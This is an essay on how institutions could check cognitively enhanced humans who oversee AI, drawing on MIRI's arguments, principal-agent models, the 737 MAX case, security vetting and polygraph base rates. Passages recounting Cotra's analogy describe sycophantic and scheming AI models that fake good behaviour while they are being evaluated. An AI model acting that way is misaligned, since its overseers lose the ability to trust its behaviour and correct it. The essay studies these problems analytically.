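# Institutional safeguards for cognitively enhanced overseers of AI

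## Why enhanced people are proposed as overseers of AI, and how they could go wrong

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence whose aims and behaviour match what people want from it. Oversight is the human work of reading an AI system's outputs, approving or refusing its actions, and deciding whether to train a more capable successor. Both get harder as the systems improve. A programmer can review a short piece of code that an AI system wrote, but people might not understand much of what a superintelligence (an AI system better than the best humans at nearly every mental task) produced well enough to review it. Most research on this problem looks for tools that help people of ordinary ability keep up. A smaller group of researchers proposes raising human intelligence until someone can solve the alignment problem or follow what the AI systems are doing.

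An enhanced overseer is a person whose cognitive ability has been raised by technical means and who holds authority over the development or use of AI. A checker is any person or body whose task is to detect or prevent failure by that overseer, such as a vetting officer, a review board or a colleague with a veto. The understanding gap consists of the matters relevant to a decision that the overseer grasps and the checker cannot. This gap is inherent in the scheme, because checkers who could follow everything the overseer understood would not need the overseer.

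### The case for smarter humans

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has made the best-known case for enhanced overseers. Two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, and its online supplement includes a page titled *Why would making humans smarter help?* MIRI argues there that alignment looks solvable in principle, but that when today's researchers believe they have a solution, their belief is poor evidence that they do. It compares them to alchemists, who reliably fooled themselves into thinking they knew how to turn lead into gold. Nuclear physics does make this possible, and MIRI's point is that knowing how to do it ought to feel different from merely being convinced that one knows, yet the alchemists were still fooled.

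Ordinary science recovers from this kind of mistake because experiments keep failing until somebody notices. MIRI thinks there would be no second attempt with superintelligence, since a misaligned one would kill everybody. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA) and posts as tsvibt, concludes in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that when people have only one attempt at a problem, they cannot rely on trial and error and have to get the theory right beforehand.

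MIRI argues against asking an AI system for the theory because a system able to solve what defeats the best human researchers is already clever enough to be dangerous, and because people have no way of checking whether its proposal would work. The second objection also applies to an enhanced human, since nobody else could check a proposal from somebody much more intelligent than Einstein. MIRI's preference for humans therefore has to come from its beliefs about the person's motives and self-knowledge. It believes that humans come "pre-aligned", with the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else, and that a modest increase in intelligence should leave that in place. It also believes that people "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might catch themselves rationalising, and might reach the point of expecting success only where they would in fact succeed.

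The claim about motives is plausible, though ordinary human motives include ambition and spite. The claim about self-knowledge has less support. MIRI's example is Einstein, who arrived at general relativity from very few observations. This is evidence that a person can reach a correct theory with little feedback, but not that he could tell his correct theories from his incorrect ones. He spent much of his last three decades on a unified field theory that did not work out. MIRI can reply that this is why it asks for people a step or two beyond Einstein, but nobody has met such people, and MIRI says only that they "might" correct their own flaws. Benson-Tilsen grants that very smart people can talk themselves into false beliefs, but he thinks this is harder to do about near and concrete dangers than about abstract and distant ones. That offers little reassurance about alignment, which is a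 highly abstract danger.

In a sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), he collects arguments against his own position, some of which he does not accept. One is that alignment research draws on patience, humility and a habit of looking for one's own mistakes, which track IQ less closely than technical problem-solving does. He gives the analogy of a three-year-old who gains an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. A commenter goes further, arguing that strategic judgement may improve very little with intelligence, because millions of people have an IQ above 145 and almost none of them work on AI risk. The inference is rough, since people choose their work for many reasons, but it counts against the assumption that good judgement comes with greater intelligence.

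The reversal test is a more general argument for enhancement. Few people think that making everybody less intelligent would lower the risk from AI, and it would be an odd coincidence if the present level of intelligence were the safest, so raising it probably helps. Benson-Tilsen himself says that this proves nothing, and the sequel contains a good reply. Societies have adapted their rules and habits to the range of minds they have, and whatever ability they have to restrain dangerous work may not survive a fast move outside that range. This reply applies especially to enhanced overseers, who would be both outside the range and in charge.

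### Three conditions and a halt

MIRI's enhanced people are researchers first. But whoever can certify that a superintelligence is safe to build holds authority over AI, whatever the job title, and a companion page, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, gives them a wider role in devising treaties, government policies and professional rules. Can ordinary people trust them with it? The supplement denies that augmented humans pose a major "human alignment" problem. It does accept a weaker one. Any group of people has principal-agent problems, meaning that those who act on behalf of others have interests of their own, and these matter far more when the group's task is to create superintelligence. MIRI expects such problems to be tractable on three conditions:

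1. The people are visibly altruistic and charitable from the start.
2. Their enhancement proceeds slowly.
3. They work in a well-designed institution with well-designed incentives.

It adds that worry about a power grab is "entirely reasonable" and that solving these problems would not necessarily be easy.

MIRI expects this but gives little argument for it. People would also have to judge whether the altruism is real, decide whether the pace is slow enough, and design the institution, and at first all of them would be of ordinary ability. MIRI claims only that governing a few enhanced humans is more feasible than governing machines with incomprehensible minds and inhuman drives. Even if that is true, three conditions stated in a sentence could still be insufficient.

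The proposal also assumes that governments first stop the development of frontier AI. MIRI grants that enhancement would not help against an AI breakthrough within the next few years, and it does not expect augmented researchers to win a race against the AI companies. It hopes that a large number of them, given years or decades, might make alignment solvable. Even then, MIRI says it is very uncertain whether the plan would work and recommends it as one option among several. *HIA and X-risk part 2* gives another reason enhancement might go badly without a halt. Research that makes AI more capable can use extra brainpower more easily than alignment research can, because it has systems to experiment on, quick feedback, and problems that many people can work on at once.

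### What the methods can do in late 2026

No method available to adults comes close to what MIRI has in mind. Stimulant drugs such as methylphenidate raise vigilance and attention in healthy volunteers, according to a 2022 review, *Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy*, but gains in memory and other higher functions may only be a side effect of being more alert. Doctors have used deep brain stimulation for decades to treat the tremors of Parkinson's disease. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen (2024) doubts that magnetic stimulation from outside the skull raises the upper limit of anyone's insight. Only hundreds of people have received brain implants, which restore lost functions by helping them move a cursor, control a robotic arm or turn thoughts into text, as Swetlitz, Rai and Tong reported in *What makes brain implants more than just a sci-fi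 fantasy* (2026). Benson-Tilsen put implants at under ten thousand connections and guessed that a major effect on problem-solving would take more than a million. Gene editing in adult brain cells still lacks a good way to deliver the editing machinery. In 2024, his optimistic upper estimate of its effect was two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points, but in *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see* (2026) he is sceptical of any large effect. Brain emulation, or running a scanned brain as software, does not exist, and he rates it the most likely of all the methods to distort a person's values.

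Benson-Tilsen's favourite method is reprogenetics, in which parents make genomic choices for their future children. It is slow, because the children have to grow up. When a reader asked whether biological methods were likely to work in time to matter, he replied that he would welcome something faster but knew of nothing faster that he expected to succeed. Small amounts of funding are beginning to arrive. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes grants from the investor Jaan Tallinn, estimated $2 million to $4 million for a 2026 round on human self-enhancement and described intelligence enhancement as a way for humans to keep pace with AI. It expects to announce its recommendations by the end of November.

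### Four failures

Suppose that one of these methods did work. The resulting overseer could fail in four ways.

One risk is concealed intent, where a person has bad aims before enhancement and hides them. The physicist Klaus Fuchs was already passing secrets to the Soviet Union when he joined the Los Alamos laboratory in 1944, and he later gave it the design of the plutonium bomb. His colleagues thought he was quiet and capable. MIRI's companion page says that humans "seem to have a chance" of telling kind people from somewhat sociopathic ones, a modest claim that is probably fair. If a candidate with bad aims were selected, enhancement would make them better at hiding those aims.

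In value change, an overseer starts with good aims and the enhancement itself alters them. A forum post, *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, retells the case of a patient with an electrode in her thalamus who found that it produced erotic sensation and pressed the button until she was neglecting all her obligations. The medical details are second-hand, but the outline is clear enough that a device implanted for one purpose took over what she wanted. Her problem was easy to see. The post treats changes that leave a person fully competent as more worrying, and gives reduced empathy for outsiders as an example. An overseer who stopped caring about people in other countries could still do excellent work, so the change could be hard to notice.

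The same post is optimistic overall. It argues that people can observe their own motives in a way that no laboratory can observe an AI system's, that this ability improves with intelligence, and that enhanced people could therefore keep their values more stable than ordinary people do. This may be right for someone who wants to keep their present values, but the argument is weaker for someone whose wish to keep them has itself changed. The post also concedes that it has no tools for the kinds of drift that are hard to predict. In addition, people who learn more sometimes drop an aim because it depended on a mistake, and a checker who cannot follow their reasons will be unable to distinguish this from damage.

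Holding power can change an overseer's aims even without an implant or drug. An overseer with the authority to approve or refuse the training of new AI systems might be honest when appointed and right in every dispute for three years. She might then come to see the outside auditors as a delay, and later as a danger, and arrange to stay when her term ends, believing this is good for everybody. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* remarks in passing that ordinary people are bad at keeping their values stable when newly powerful. Enhanced people could be worse. *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that being the cleverest people around may leave them overconfident about when it is acceptable to break a norm, and closed to advice from anyone else.

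The remaining failure is undetected error, where the aims are good but the judgement is wrong, as with the alchemists. After years of work, an overseer might sincerely certify an unsafe training method as safe. Adding more enhanced people helps less if they are all alike. Benson-Tilsen warns that an early cohort who benefited from enhancement might form a close community, fail in correlated ways and check each other's flaws less. A shared error, which several people make because they have the same training, enhancement or information, looks to outsiders like agreement among experts.

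A checker cannot see which of the four failures is occurring. Suppose the overseer orders the release of a system that the review board thinks is dangerous, and gives reasons that the board cannot follow. Any of the four failures would produce that order, and so would an overseer who was right. *HIA and X-risk part 2* lists among its reasons for concern that society would be worse at understanding what enhanced people are doing and at detecting when they are mistaken, lying or overconfident.

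### What counts as evidence

Nobody has observed any of these failures in a strongly enhanced overseer, because there has never been one. The evidence on how to check such a person is therefore indirect, and it varies in worth. The largest body concerns institutions in which people supervise others who know more than they do, such as security services that screen scientists, courts that hear expert witnesses, and legislatures that oversee central banks. In most of these, the supervisor can call in another expert of equal ability, which would be impossible with the first enhanced overseer. Medical studies record changes in mood, personality and judgement after a change to the brain, but mostly in patients and without any large gain in ability. AI researchers run experiments in which a weaker judge, human or machine, assesses the answers of a stronger system. These come nearest to reproducing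 the understanding gap, since the experimenters can deliberately widen it and measure how often the judge goes wrong, but measuring this generally requires questions whose answers somebody already knows. Mathematical models of voting and delegation show exactly when a rule works, given assumptions about how independent and honest the people are, but those assumptions are in doubt for enhanced overseers.

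## Checking someone who understands more than you do

In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2021) asks readers to imagine being an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and has no trusted adult to advise them. The child must hire an adult to run the company, invest the money and make the decisions a parent would make, such as where the child lives and goes to school. There are no CVs or references, so the child must choose using an interview or work trial of their own design. The many applicants drawn by the money include saints, who want the child to do well in the long run, sycophants, who will do whatever pleases the child now or satisfies the letter of the instructions, and schemers, who want the company for their own purposes.

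The child could ask every candidate to explain their plans and hire the one who makes the most sense to her. But an eight-year-old does not know which investment strategy is sound, so she may hire a sycophant with an appealing but terrible plan, or a schemer who says whatever will get him hired. She could instead show the candidates how she would decide things and pick the adult who decides most like her. But an adult who really made decisions like an eight-year-old's would probably ruin a company, and a schemer could fake the resemblance. Or she could let several adults run everything for a while and keep whoever made her happiest or richest. A sycophant would do well in that trial because it measures short-term satisfaction, and a schemer would behave well because he knows the trial will end.

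Cotra wrote this about training AI models, with the child in the place of the human trainers, and she calls the analogy imperfect. It fits the people checking an enhanced overseer fairly well. They have one advantage over the child, because the overseer used to be an ordinary adult, with colleagues, records and a past they can look into. But they will not grow into the overseer's understanding, and might never find out that they made a mistake. Cotra's child realises hers when she grows up, though probably too late to recover the money.

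*High-level hopes for AI alignment*, a later post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, which also carried Cotra's essay, suggests some things that might help the child. She might be able to read minds, limit what the adult is allowed to do or know, or have the candidates criticise each other so that she only has to verify basic facts. Nobody can yet read a person's aims from their brain, but people checking an enhanced overseer could use the other two ideas. If these two ideas work, they do so by making the child's job easier, without making her any cleverer.

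### Secrecy, disagreement and the gap

When an enhanced overseer asks a review board to approve the training of a new AI system, a board member might hesitate for three different reasons. The first is secrecy: somebody may have withheld the test results, and she needs access to them. The second is disagreement: she may have seen and understood everything but concluded that the benefits do not justify the risk, which people settle by bargaining or voting. The third is an understanding gap: she may have every document, as much time as she wants and an overseer who explains patiently, and still be unable to tell whether the argument for safety holds. Neither more documents nor a vote will close that gap.

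Lack of time is also separate from lack of understanding. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues and published by the UK's AI Security Institute, lists five bottlenecks in the human supervision of AI. Limited attention, contested values and "expertise-limited verification" are separate items on the list, and the understanding gap is an extreme form of the third. A quick test is whether the checker could judge the matter if she had full access and a free year. If she could, the problem is not an understanding gap.

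Real cases mix these problems. Checkers who do not understand a subject also do not know which documents to ask for, so it is easier to hide things from them. An overseer can also present a disagreement as a gap in understanding. Suppose she puts the chance of a catastrophe from a new system at 1% and considers that acceptable, but the board does not. The board might be unable to confirm the 1%, but it can decide without special insight that 1% is too much. If the overseer tells the board that the whole question is beyond it, she is claiming more authority than her understanding gives her.

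The gap in understanding matters most because it makes approval a poor sign of correctness. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses plans to have AI agents do alignment research, much of which consists of fuzzy tasks where people cannot easily tell good work from bad. It argues that training the agents on human feedback is insufficient for such tasks, because human approval does not indicate correctness. The same reasoning applies to a board that signs an enhanced overseer's safety argument. The signature is evidence that the argument convinced the board, but an unsound argument from someone much better at arguing than any board member would do that too.

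### Formal and real authority

The board in this example still has the right to refuse. The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models mathematically how much such a right matters. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. For example, shareholders formally control a company's board, but top executives may dominate it in practice, and those executives often approve projects proposed by their own divisions with little scrutiny.

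The model has a principal, who holds formal authority, and an agent, who works for her. They can carry out one project or none. At the start all the projects look alike, and at least one would be very bad for the principal and at least one very bad for the agent, so neither wants to pick blindly. Doing nothing is worth zero. The principal's favourite project is worth B to her. The agent has a favourite of his own, which is worth αB to her on average, where α is greater than 0 and at most 1 and measures how far their interests coincide. Each then tries to learn what the projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e.

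If the principal learns the payoffs, she chooses her own favourite, whatever the agent says. If only the agent learns them, he recommends his favourite and she accepts it, because it benefits her on average and a project she picked herself might be much worse. If neither learns them, they do nothing. The agent's choice therefore prevails when he alone learns the payoffs, which happens with probability (1−E)e.

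Suppose e is 0.9. When E is 0.8, the agent gets his way in 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%, of cases. When E falls to 0.05, he gets his way in 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%. The principal has the same rights in both cases. The table shows all the outcomes and their value to the principal, before subtracting anything for her own effort. It gives that value for an agent who mostly shares her interests (α = 0.9) and for one who hardly does (α = 0.1).

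| E | Principal's choice | Agent's choice | Nothing happens | Value if α = 0.9 | Value if α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80% | 18% | 2% | 96% of B | 82% of B |
| 0.05 | 5% | 85.5% | 9.5% | 82% of B | 14% of B |

An informed principal with an agent who hardly shares her interests does about as well as an ignorant principal with a loyal agent. When the principal is ignorant, the outcome depends almost entirely on α, the agent's motives, which she cannot learn about by studying his projects. This is why MIRI's case for enhanced overseers relies so heavily on their being good people.

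The model differs from the situation of an enhanced overseer in two important ways. First, E depends on effort in the model. Aghion and Tirole show that a principal with too many subordinates, or with an urgent decision to make, checks less and accepts more, and that she could check more if she had more time. (She may not want to, since an agent who expects her to overrule him puts less work into finding good projects.) More time and staff would help a board much less when the overseer understands more than it does. Raising E would take so much effort that E would stay near zero however much time and staff the board used.

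The model also assumes that the agent's favourite project is, on average, better for the principal than doing nothing. That is doubtful when the project is a powerful AI system. Suppose a wrong approval would do a thousand times as much harm as a right one would do good. A board that cannot distinguish between proposals should then approve them only if it is more than about 99.9% confident that the overseer's proposals are good. If it were 99% confident, it should refuse every proposal, and the overseer would have no real authority. Such a board can therefore only sign all the proposals, which removes the check, or sign none, which wastes the overseer.

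Aghion and Tirole describe a partial solution in a footnote. If one of the projects is harmful, an uninformed principal can withhold her consent until the agent shows her that he is not proposing that one. This requires what they call hard information, which the principal can verify once she sees it. She cannot verify soft information, so she has to treat it as a suggestion. The understanding gap turns hard information into soft, because a board of laymen has to take a mathematician's word for a proof that another mathematician could check.

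### Regulating people outside the normal range

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen extends the worry from single boards to society as a whole and calls it "intrinsic regulatory escape". Enhanced people would differ from the people existing institutions deal with, because of who chooses enhancement, side effects of the method, or the intelligence itself, so society would be worse at regulating them. Besides the trouble with detecting lies, errors and overconfidence, he expects society to be worse at passing on its values to them, persuading them of dangers with arguments designed for other people, and carrying out punishments. He also suggests that the contest between researchers and regulators may have a rough threshold past which regulators lose control, and compares this to tax evasion and media piracy.

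He says these reasons might turn out to matter, and that many on his list do not match his actual beliefs as written. His scenario is also different, because he assumes that anyone can get enhancement and worries about those who would go on to build dangerous AI. A few selected overseers in one building would be much easier to find and punish than thousands of researchers around the world, but selecting them does not make their lies easier to detect.

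Society already oversees people who know more than their overseers. Voudouris and colleagues remark that social norms and institutions make delegating to humans "tolerably safe", in contrast to delegating to AI. If those institutions oversee specialists well, that would count against Benson-Tilsen's view. The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-documented case where they failed to do so.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers, and the agency lets some of the manufacturer's employees do part of this work on its behalf. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how the MAX was developed and certified, and how two of the planes crashed. The plane had larger engines in a new position, which made it less stable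 in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, based on a single sensor's reading. The FAA certified the plane in March 2017. False sensor readings set off MCAS on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

The FAA then convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel that included regulators from several other countries and published *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel concluded that the FAA knew too little about how MCAS worked, and was too little involved, to properly assess Boeing's proposals for certifying it. DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification* reports that the agency lacked the staff and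 expertise to oversee the change, and AVweb's *Review Panel* reports that nobody evaluated MCAS as one complete function during certification. The FAA had very little real authority over the design despite its formal authority.

Secrecy played a large part in this case, which looks like an understanding gap but mostly wasn't one. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing did not tell the FAA that one of its test pilots had needed more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, a delay he considered catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds, but no rule required Boeing to share the result. In 2013 a Boeing employee authorized to act for the FAA agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing function, which would avoid stricter certification requirements and extra pilot training. Another such employee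 raised concerns inside the company in 2016 about false sensor readings and repeated activation, but did not pass them on to the FAA.

Enforcement was also weak. Several career officials documented cases in which FAA technical experts understood a problem with a Boeing design and objected, but FAA managers overruled them and sided with the company.

Some of the problem was also a real lack of understanding. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reports the panel's finding that the FAA's certification requirements had not kept up with increasingly complex aircraft. Even inside Boeing, according to the House committee, the chief project engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it. But this ignorance could be fixed, because ordinary engineers with access to the files could understand MCAS. The review panel delivered its analysis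 in October 2019, about seven months after the second crash.

The case therefore gives Benson-Tilsen only partial support. It reflects badly on institutions, because the FAA failed at a much easier task than checking an enhanced overseer, one where hiring more engineers and demanding more documents would have helped. But it is little evidence that great intelligence defeats regulators, since nobody at Boeing was cognitively enhanced. More encouragingly, China, the European Union and Canada grounded the plane within three days of the second crash, and the FAA followed, long before the accident investigators had finished. Regulators could act without understanding MCAS because two new planes of the same model had crashed in under five months. The House committee also notes that aviation safety had advanced greatly over the previous two decades, a period in which the FAA relied heavily on manufacturers'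 staff.

But much of that progress came from studying accidents. Aircraft regulators can make up for a poor understanding of a design by watching how it performs in service, although failures there can kill people. If MIRI is right that there would be no second attempt at aligning a superintelligence, the people checking an enhanced overseer cannot rely on this method for her most important decision, though they could still use it for smaller ones.

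### What the checker has to do

The grounding of the 737 MAX succeeded where certification had failed because it made a different demand on the regulators. Any check on an enhanced overseer can be sorted in the same way, by asking which of these the checker must do for it to work:

1. Follow the overseer's reasons.
2. Test only the result.
3. Observe only the overseer's conduct.
4. Merely hold a share of the power.

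An understanding-dependent check, such as a board judging whether a safety argument is sound, works only if the checker can follow the overseer's reasoning. It becomes less reliable as the gap in understanding between overseer and checker widens. An understanding-independent check relies on something the checker can observe without following that reasoning, such as a date, a count of approvals or a locked door.

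Some of an overseer's results are easy for less knowledgeable people to check, and others are not. If she claims to have found the two prime factors of a 300-digit number, anyone with a computer can multiply them to check, without knowing how she found them. Nobody knows of a comparable test for a claim that an AI system will still be safe when it is powerful enough to escape human control. Someone also has to judge whether a test measures the right thing. The child in Cotra's analogy could read her bank balance accurately, but it was a poor measure of whether she had hired the right adult.

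Conduct is easier to observe. A checker of ordinary ability can find out whether the overseer met the auditors when she was supposed to, took money from an AI company, or logged in to the training system at night, although a clever overseer will know what the checker is looking for. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* gives the example of the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean during a crackdown on doping because he was running an unusually sophisticated operation to hide it. The post also compares the problem to that of King Lear, who had to predict how his daughters would treat him once they had power, based on how they behaved while he still had it. Good conduct under supervision is weaker evidence when the overseer expects to escape supervision.

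Dividing the power seems to avoid these problems. If starting a training run takes two keys and an official of ordinary intelligence holds one of them, the overseer cannot start it alone, however brilliant. But the official may still have to judge the overseer's reasons, depending on how she decides when to turn her key. If she turns it whenever the overseer's explanation satisfies her, she is in the position of the uninformed principal, and the overseer has the real authority. She needs to understand very little if she turns it only after an outside audit has ended and three named people have signed. Letting rival candidates criticise each other is also an attempt to replace judging reasons with checking facts that take no expertise to verify, although choosing between two experts is itself difficult.

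Even the purest version needs someone who is both able and willing to enforce it. A locked door is no use if the overseer designed the lock, and an official achieves nothing by withholding her key if the engineers will start the run anyway. On willingness, Aghion and Tirole consider a principal who can stop a project after it has begun, but only at a cost, so she stops it only if she discovers that letting it continue would cause a larger loss. An ignorant principal may never discover that loss, but she can clearly see the cost of stopping. The FAA's managers had the power to back their own experts and did not use it. The OpenAI board dismissed its chief executive in 2023 but took him back within days.

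The enforcer must also be someone the overseer cannot talk out of enforcing the rules. Benson-Tilsen suggests that enhanced people might be especially able to persuade society, wrongly, to let them pursue dangerous AI, and that society might trust them too much to begin with. Imagine that the audit in the two-key example will take another six weeks. The overseer tells the official that a reckless foreign laboratory will finish its own system in four, and that only an immediate start can prevent a disaster. The official can find no flaw in this argument. If she approves the start because of it, the rule about the audit no longer protects anyone, because an overseer with bad aims could have argued equally well. If she refuses to consider such arguments, she will sometimes block an overseer who is right, possibly at the worst moment.

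Any check that works without understanding has that drawback. The people who write the rules can reduce it by listing exceptions in advance, if these depend on facts the official can confirm herself, such as the death of an auditor or a written court order. An exception for "emergencies" would give the overseer the second key if only she can recognise an emergency.

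## Vetting candidates before enhancement

Vetting means investigating a person's history, character and health to decide whether to trust them with a post. Entry screening happens once, before the appointment, while continuous monitoring checks throughout the person's time in the post for signs that the first judgement was wrong or has gone out of date. An enhancement project can screen candidates while they still have ordinary abilities, before the understanding gap opens, but whoever monitors them afterwards has to do so despite the gap.

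Vetting is attractive mainly because of this timing, and MIRI's first condition, visible altruism from the start, depends on vetting candidates well. The closest evidence comes from governments, which have spent decades vetting people who handle secrets and nuclear weapons.

### Security clearance in the United States

US agencies use the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017) to decide who may see classified information or hold a post in which they could damage national security. The Director of National Intelligence, who sets vetting policy for these posts as Security Executive Agent, issued the guidelines. An applicant first fills in a long questionnaire about their past. Investigators check the answers and collect records. An official called an adjudicator then assesses the file under 13 headings, including allegiance, foreign influence, finances, alcohol, psychological conditions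 and criminal conduct.

Under the "whole-person concept", the adjudicator weighs all the reliable information, favourable and unfavourable, and makes an overall common-sense judgement rather than adding up a score. For any bad conduct, she considers how serious and how recent it was, how old the person was, why they did it, whether someone could use it to blackmail them, and whether they are likely to do it again. Someone who spent a few months around an extremist group out of curiosity and then left might still get a clearance. Lying about it on the form would be serious in itself, because the process relies on applicants for much of the information. The adjudicator must refuse clearance if doubt remains.

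According to the guidelines, there is "no positive test for allegiance", only negative indicators such as support for hostile acts. A clearance therefore means that investigators found nothing bad enough to deny it. A disloyal person who has never acted disloyally will have the same file as a loyal one.

The guidelines also do not apply to the President, the Vice President, members of Congress, Supreme Court justices or federal judges whom the President appoints. An overseer who decides whether the world's most powerful AI system gets built might have more in common with these officials than with an analyst who reads secret cables. Vetting her requires a body that has the power to reject her and keeps that power after she takes office.

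Until recently, agencies reinvestigated people with clearances every few years. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which answers to the President for vetting reform, records that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) retired these reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. Continuous vetting has replaced them. DCSA's *Continuous Vetting* explains that automated checks draw on criminal, terrorism and financial databases and on public records at any time while a person is eligible. When a check produces an alert, DCSA decides whether it is valid and worth pursuing. Investigators then gather the facts, and adjudicators decide whether the person keeps the clearance. Contractors must also submit an updated questionnaire every five years, according to DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year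 Update Criteria* (2026).

The new system is unfinished. The Performance Accountability Council puts enrolment at 78% and does not expect to cover the whole workforce until September 2028. It rates its own progress on managing risk as "Poor", the second-lowest of five grades. Its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) shows the backlog of alerts that need an investigation rising from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter. The trade site ExecutiveGov reports that the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in a quarter and classed 92% as low-risk and 2% as high-risk, with an average review time of 13 days. That is quick for an alert about an unpaid debt, but an overseer with access to a training system could do a lot of damage in that time.

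Agencies also let most people start work before their full investigation is finished. The Performance Accountability Council estimates from incomplete data that about 80% of new workers begin after a preliminary check. An enhancement project could not safely do this, because the person would already be enhanced if the investigation later found a problem.

Continuous vetting largely doesn't require the investigator to understand the employee's work, because it checks databases for arrests, debts and foreign travel. These are typical of people who sell secrets or lose control of their lives, but an overseer who wanted to keep power over AI for herself might have none of them.

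### The Human Reliability Program

The US Department of Energy applies a stricter regime to some nuclear posts. According to the Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* (2018), it covers people with unescorted access to certain nuclear materials, nuclear explosive devices, facilities and programmes. The text of the regulation in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires them to hold a "Q" access authorization, the department's highest clearance, before they can enter the programme at all. They must not have used a hallucinogen in the past five years. They then go through the same process at entry and every year afterwards:

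1. A supervisor reviews everything that bears on whether the person can do the job reliably and safely.
2. A medical assessment covers physical and mental fitness.
3. A management official evaluates the results of both, together with drug and alcohol tests, which come at random at least once every 12 months.
4. The department makes its own personnel security decision.

According to the Department of Energy's *What Is the HRP?*, some posts also require a counterintelligence evaluation. Under the rules FindLaw reproduces, the management official must act on any safety or security concern about a certified person.

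The programme treats unreliability as a danger in its own right, because a loyal technician who is drunk or severely depressed can still cause a nuclear accident. This approach is closer to what an enhancement project needs, since value change and undetected error do not require bad intentions either. The medical assessment would transfer best. Doctors would have a record of how each candidate thought, slept and behaved before the intervention, and they could notice that an overseer had stopped sleeping or lost interest in her children without following her work on alignment. The supervisor's review would transfer less well, because supervisors can usually recognise a nuclear technician's careless work but might not recognise an enhanced overseer's.

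It is hard to say how much harm the programme prevents, because sabotage by nuclear workers is rare and no comparable group of workers goes unchecked.

### The polygraph and the problem of rare spies

A reliable lie detector would provide the positive test that the clearance system lacks. A polygraph examiner asks questions while recording heart rate and other bodily responses, then infers from the charts whether the person is lying. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the science for the Department of Energy, which was using polygraphs to screen its staff. All 57 studies it used to measure accuracy concerned specific incidents, usually mock crimes. The Council expected lower accuracy in screening because a question such as "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" is much vaguer than one about a wallet that someone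 has "stolen" in a laboratory, where the person knows exactly what he is lying about.

The Council then calculated what would happen if the test were more accurate than anyone had reason to expect. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. At 0.90, if you picked one liar and one truthful person at random, the liar would have the more suspicious result 90% of the time. The Council imagined testing 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, with two different thresholds for failing.

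| Threshold | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 |

More than 99% of the people who fail at the first threshold are innocent, while at the second, most of the spies pass and keep their jobs. The National Research Council found that the base rate, the share of test-takers who are guilty, matters far more than the threshold or the test's accuracy. If half of the 10,000 were guilty, as might be true of criminal suspects, most people who failed would be guilty. The same arithmetic applies to any test of similar accuracy, so a brain scan or questionnaire would need to be much more accurate than the polygraph to avoid this trade-off.

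The Council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for agencies to rely on in screening employees. It called the evidence "scanty and scientifically weak" in the final chapter of its report. The Department of Energy later reduced the number of employees it screened this way from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

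The National Research Council thought polygraph screening could deter people from breaking the rules and lead some to confess. These benefits depend on people believing that the test works. Candidates for enhancement would be unusually clever and well-read, and many would know that it works poorly. The Council also warned that trained people can alter the bodily responses the polygraph measures, and that agencies that trust the test too much may relax their other precautions.

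### Choosing 20 people from 1,000

The Council's objection is less serious for an enhancement project. An agency that fails 1,598 loyal employees has to investigate them all or lose them, while a project that needs 20 overseers can turn away many honest candidates and still fill every place, though this is unfair to the people it rejects.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates conceal bad intent. The screen catches 80% of them and wrongly rejects 16% of the others, the same rates as in the Council's first case. Two bad candidates pass, along with about 832 honest ones, so the share of bad candidates falls from 1% to about 0.24%. If the project picks 20 people at random from those who passed, the chance that at least one is bad is 1 − (1 − 0.0024)²⁰, or about 5%. Without the screen, it would be about 18%.

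| Screen | Bad share among those passed | Chance of at least one bad appointee in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 18% |
| Catches half of the bad candidates | 0.6% | 11% |
| Catches 80% | 0.24% | 5% |
| Two independent screens that each catch 80% | 0.06% | 1% |

The last row is probably too optimistic because it assumes the two screens are independent, and a good liar is likely to do well in both the interview and the questionnaire. The National Research Council saw theoretical reasons to expect combining methods to help, but found no serious research on it.

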